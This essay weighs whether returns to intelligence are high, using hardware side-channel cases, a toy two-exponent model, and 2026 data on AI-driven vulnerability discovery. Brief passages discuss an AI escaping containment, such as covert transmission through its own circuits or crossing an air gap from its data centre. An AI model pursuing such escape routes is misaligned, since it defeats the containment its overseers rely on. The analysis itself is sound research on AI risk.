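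Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes three possibilities for the returns to intelligence. In an "intelligence fizzle", an AI's performance grows only as the logarithm of the effort it spends on improving itself. In "combustion", growth stays roughly exponential, as in the world economy. In an "explosion", each improvement is more than enough to produce the next. Yudkowsky expects large returns, and argues for an explosion on the grounds that human evolution did not need ten times as long for each further substantial gain in intelligence.

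Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) cites the evolved radio to warn that even a simple search can produce unexpected solutions. It also advises enclosing an isolated AI in metal mesh, in case it uses its own circuits to transmit. That advice makes sense if there is a real chance that the AI would find such a channel. A claim about returns to intelligence needs more evidence, because it concerns how much each successive gain in intelligence yields. Bostrom treats that question separately, modeling an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement.

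### Writers who expect something else to run short

In a 2024 essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little once the planes run out. The limits he lists for when intelligence is plentiful include the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human institutions and the laws of physics. Amodei still expects large returns in some fields, and thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

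Others expect lower returns. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), argues that intelligence is always adapted to particular circumstances and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the individual brain, in culture and tools. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, improving computer chips at the usual rate came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), doubt that many real tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, which people can restrict.

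The book's website answers the point about slow experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. It concedes that speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole by less. If a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse reduces the trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast. But it argues that a clever experimenter can also shorten the part that remains. The experimenter can sometimes find the answer in old data, use a quicker test, run several tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

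An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes the wider dispute as one about "magic", such as an AI crossing an air gap to escape its data centre. Skeptics say such things may be physically impossible. Others reply that a chimp in a tree would feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. The analogy shows that an agent can be wrong about what is possible, but it doesn't help anyone judge which of today's apparent impossibilities are real.

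### Omitted behaviour and unlisted uses

Devices clearly behave in ways their design models omit. Every physical case is an example, and engineers leave such behaviour out of the models on purpose. It would be surprising if any complex device were an exception.

The cases also show that some of this behaviour is useful. They give weaker support to the claim that nobody could have listed the useful behaviour beforehand, because specialists often knew the physics, as they did for Rowhammer and the laser attack on microphones. Someone who had gathered this knowledge could have listed most of the effects behind the attacks, though perhaps not the effect in Thompson's tone discriminator.

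However, people can know about an effect without knowing how to use it. The parts of Spectre were public for years before anyone combined them, partly because few people knew both processor design and side channels. An agent that had read everything on both subjects would have had an advantage. But that advantage comes from breadth, and it may be a one-time gain, because once an agent has read the existing manuals, becoming smarter does not give it more of them to read.

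Nearly all the cases also come from electronics, which people build so that tiny signals have large effects. A logic gate is an amplifier, and one flipped bit in a page table can give an attacker the whole computer, whereas a small disturbance in a brick wall stays small. Defenders of the inference to high returns can reply that cells and brains also amplify small signals, since a change to one letter of DNA can cause a disease, and that computers now control much of the rest of the world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the right email can send cargo across the globe. The point about computers extends the lesson to whatever they control, but the point about cells and brains is only a reason to look for similar affordances there, because the searches described here examined neither.

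### Whether a smarter agent finds more

Few of the cases compare a more intelligent searcher with a less intelligent one on the same task, so they provide little evidence about whether returns to intelligence are high. Thompson's genetic algorithm had no understanding of electronics and succeeded by running a great many trials on a real chip. Perhaps the main limit is access to hardware, and extra thought adds little.

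Yudkowsky treats search and intelligence as partial substitutes. Natural selection has no foresight, and by one simple estimate it went through between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ organisms before humans evolved. Human engineers have outperformed it at particular tasks in a tiny fraction of the time, because they understand enough to skip most of the bad options. In Thompson's experiment, the trials took more than two weeks at five seconds each, so a searcher who thought a thousand times faster but ran the same trials would save almost no time. A searcher who understood the chip well enough to need only 1% of the trials would finish in about three and a half hours.

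Blacksmith is the best evidence that thought can reduce the amount of search needed. Its random search did far better once people had worked out what to vary. This shows that human-level thought helped, but not what greater-than-human thought would add.

Some facts can only be learned by measurement. Whitley and colleagues compared nominally identical chips that ran at slightly different speeds. The chips share one data sheet, so reasoning from it cannot reveal which is fastest. *That Alien Message* allows for this when it says that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A smarter agent might need fewer measurements of a particular chip, but it would still need some.

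The record also consists almost entirely of successes. One success shows that such discoveries are possible, but estimating how often they happen requires counting failures too. The few failures that studies report are devices that resisted an attack, such as the modules that TRRespass could not disturb. Nobody counts the ideas that experts tried briefly and dropped.

Go shows more clearly how one searcher found more as it became stronger. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver describes 40 days in which AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself. It first found the corner patterns that people had developed over thousands of years. Later it abandoned some of them for patterns that people did not know, which leading players now study. Go differs from a search for uses of stray capacitance, though, because its rules are complete and a computer can play out a game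 with very little computation and determine the winner with certainty.

### Whether the finds keep paying

The last step in the argument is that the discoveries are valuable enough to keep returns to intelligence high. Unconstrained evolved circuits have had almost no value for engineering so far.

The security cases show higher returns, but many of the attacks are slow or fragile. The key stolen through a power light was 378 bits long, and the phone had to sign messages continuously for about an hour, according to a footnote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is about ten seconds per bit. To take over a computer with Rowhammer, an attacker normally has to run a program on it, know its hardware and software in detail, and have enough time. The attack would be far harder against three computers that compare their results and accept the majority result, since the attacker would have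 to produce the same error in two of them at once.

These discoveries can still be valuable, and even a small trick can matter a great deal when it removes the last obstacle to something large. A few hundred bits are enough if they are the right ones. Thompson also made his circuits less fragile by testing candidates under more varied conditions. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, argues that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to great effect.

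However, a trick adds only its advantage over the best ordinary method. An intelligent agent would presumably use the easiest method, as spies did when they crossed air gaps with USB drives, so having many exotic methods would add little as long as an easy one still worked.

Defenders also gain from intelligence. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than public ones at finding software flaws. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares these companies with technology firms, mainly Chinese, that could not get the model. Companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points,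 from 1.4%.

In the comparison with large firms outside China, the exploited share fell by more than half only because disclosures more than doubled while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The study therefore shows that defenders used a better model to make many more repairs without giving attackers more flaws to exploit, but it does not show that attackers succeeded less often.

Anthropic also deliberately gave the companies a head start, and attackers who obtained such a model first might do better. In such a contest, the benefit depends on the lead over the other side. If both sides improve equally, each may discover far more without gaining an advantage over the other. That weakens any general claim that intelligence brings returns, though a side that falls behind is still worse off.

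### A model with two exponents

An illustrative model, which nobody has fitted to data, shows why discoveries alone cannot settle whether returns to intelligence are high. Suppose every hidden affordance has a difficulty $d$, and an agent of ability $c$ can find all those with difficulty up to $c$. Let $d^a$ be the number of affordances with difficulty up to $d$, and let $d^{-b}$ be the value of each one at difficulty $d$. The exponent $a$ sets how quickly the number of affordances grows with difficulty, and $b$ sets how quickly their value shrinks.

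A small increase in ability uncovers new affordances at a rate of $a\,c^{a-1}$, each worth $c^{-b}$. The marginal return is therefore

$$M(c)=a\,c^{a-1}\times c^{-b}=a\,c^{\,a-1-b}$$

The marginal return rises with ability if $a$ is greater than $1+b$, stays level if they are equal, and falls if $a$ is smaller. The table gives one example of each case with $b=1$, which means that an affordance twice as hard to find is worth half as much. Marginal returns are shown relative to the marginal return at ability 1.

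| $a$ | Affordances found when ability doubles | Marginal return at ability 2 | At ability 4 | At ability 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times as many | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Twice as many | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

In the bottom row, the supply of tricks never runs out, and doubling an agent's ability always doubles the number it knows. The marginal return still halves with each doubling, so the total payoff grows as the logarithm of ability, the kind of curve behind Yudkowsky's "fizzle". Someone who only collected stories of surprising discoveries would keep finding them in all three rows.

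Returns that diminish can also count as high, if the definition only requires them to diminish gracefully. With $a=1.9$ and $b=1$, for example, doubling an agent's ability lowers its marginal return by only 7%.

The cases are not enough to estimate either exponent. Estimating $a$ would require knowing how many affordances exist at each level of difficulty, and the cases include only those that somebody found. Their difficulty is also unclear because it depends on the tools available. Osiris can test billions of instruction combinations in days, so an effect that would once have taken an expert years to find may now take only a few hours of computing. Estimating $b$ would require measuring every payoff in the same unit, but a bit flip that is worthless on one computer can be extremely valuable on another. Both exponents could also differ between domains, such as memory chips and proteins.

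Ability itself has no natural unit either. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among Walsh's objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the top row of the model, returns rise because the total payoff is proportional to $c^2$. If ability is measured on a new scale equal to the square of the old one, the total payoff grows linearly and the marginal return is constant, even though neither the agent nor the world has changed. One therefore has to choose a unit that matters for some purpose, such as computing power, money or research time, before saying whether returns rise or fall.

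Economists' models of AI research have a similar structure. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the growth rate of AI technology is, in effect,

$$g=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of the technology, $R$ is research capacity and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and $\beta$ for ideas getting harder to find. If better AI raises research capacity in proportion to $A^{\varepsilon}$, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda\varepsilon-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda\varepsilon$ is greater than $\beta$. In the long run, the slower of two processes sets $\varepsilon$: the growth of effective computing power, and the loosening of the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Here, too, two tendencies pull against each other, and a long list of past discoveries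 would not reveal which is stronger.

### Counting the flaws that remain

Security specialists have long argued over whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of what an attacker could find, and searching the same code gradually stops turning up new ones. If they are dense, a repair makes little difference because there are always more to find. The question of sparse or dense is close to asking about $a$ for one kind of target.

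The overlap between separate teams offers a way to estimate the total. Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams independently find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two teams each find 100 flaws, an overlap of 50 suggests a total of 200, and an overlap of 5 suggests 2,000. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Flaws that neither team can find do not affect the estimate, and those are the ones a more intelligent searcher would add.

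*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unreported flaws each year. At that rate, it would take nearly 12 years for others to find half of them. The low rate could mean that there are many flaws to find, or that few people were looking for them. By contrast, Intel received several reports of Spectre and Meltdown within months. Rediscovery therefore depends partly on whether researchers happen to be looking in the same place at the same time.

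Another approach is to check whether old code runs out of flaws. Lbath and colleagues report that one study of mature software found no clear sign of this, while another found that discoveries of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, declined after years of audits. They consider the question open.

Stronger AI models have since searched much of the same software. According to Lbath and colleagues, the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were serious. Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old in widely used code became several times as common. Decades of human searching and fuzzing had clearly left many flaws just beyond the reach of earlier methods.

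Disclosure counts reflect both greater ability and much greater effort, though. Searching became cheaper, and many more people and programs did it. Lbath and colleagues found that by October 2025, before the most capable restricted models appeared, AI agents could discover, confirm and repair real flaws without human help. Within months, freely downloadable models could discover and confirm them. Some of the rise may therefore come from running adequate models on far more code. Some observers expect one thorough sweep to exhaust the supply of flaws. A single year of high counts is consistent with that view, but also with flaws being too numerous for one sweep to exhaust.

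Project Glasswing separates the two a little better, because companies with and without the new model were working over the same months. On ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with about 40 for the best public models, and the companies with access to it disclosed more than twice as many flaws. Within this range, greater ability seems to have led to many more discoveries. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on these companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The new model may have left few flaws for people to find in the code it searched, or the researchers may have moved on because they expected to be beaten to any discovery.

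Browsers are a harder test, since their makers pay outsiders to find flaws. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), AI agents had to trigger known, repaired flaws in the engines that run web programs. Some of their attempts also broke the newest versions, exposing two unknown flaws in V8, the engine in Google's Chrome, and one in Mozilla's SpiderMonkey that somebody had already reported. Google paid $20,000 for one of the V8 flaws. Three flaws, one of them a duplicate, are far too small a sample for the fish-counting formula, but they show that well-searched code still contained serious flaws that a model could find without being asked to.

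Estimating $a$ requires knowing the weakest searcher that could find each flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) could supply part of this information. It tests whether ten models, all either small or freely downloadable, can find 95 flaws that an AI system had already found in established open-source projects. The models receive the relevant files but no description of the flaws. Being told where to look removes a large part of the work, so success on this test would understate the ability needed to make the original discovery.

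All these counts concern mistakes in software, where a model can read the complete source code and test its ideas quickly. Hidden affordances in hardware are not in its description, and each test takes time on a real device. To measure returns to intelligence in hardware search, researchers would need to give searchers of different ability the same devices and the same number of tests, and publish what each searcher failed to find.
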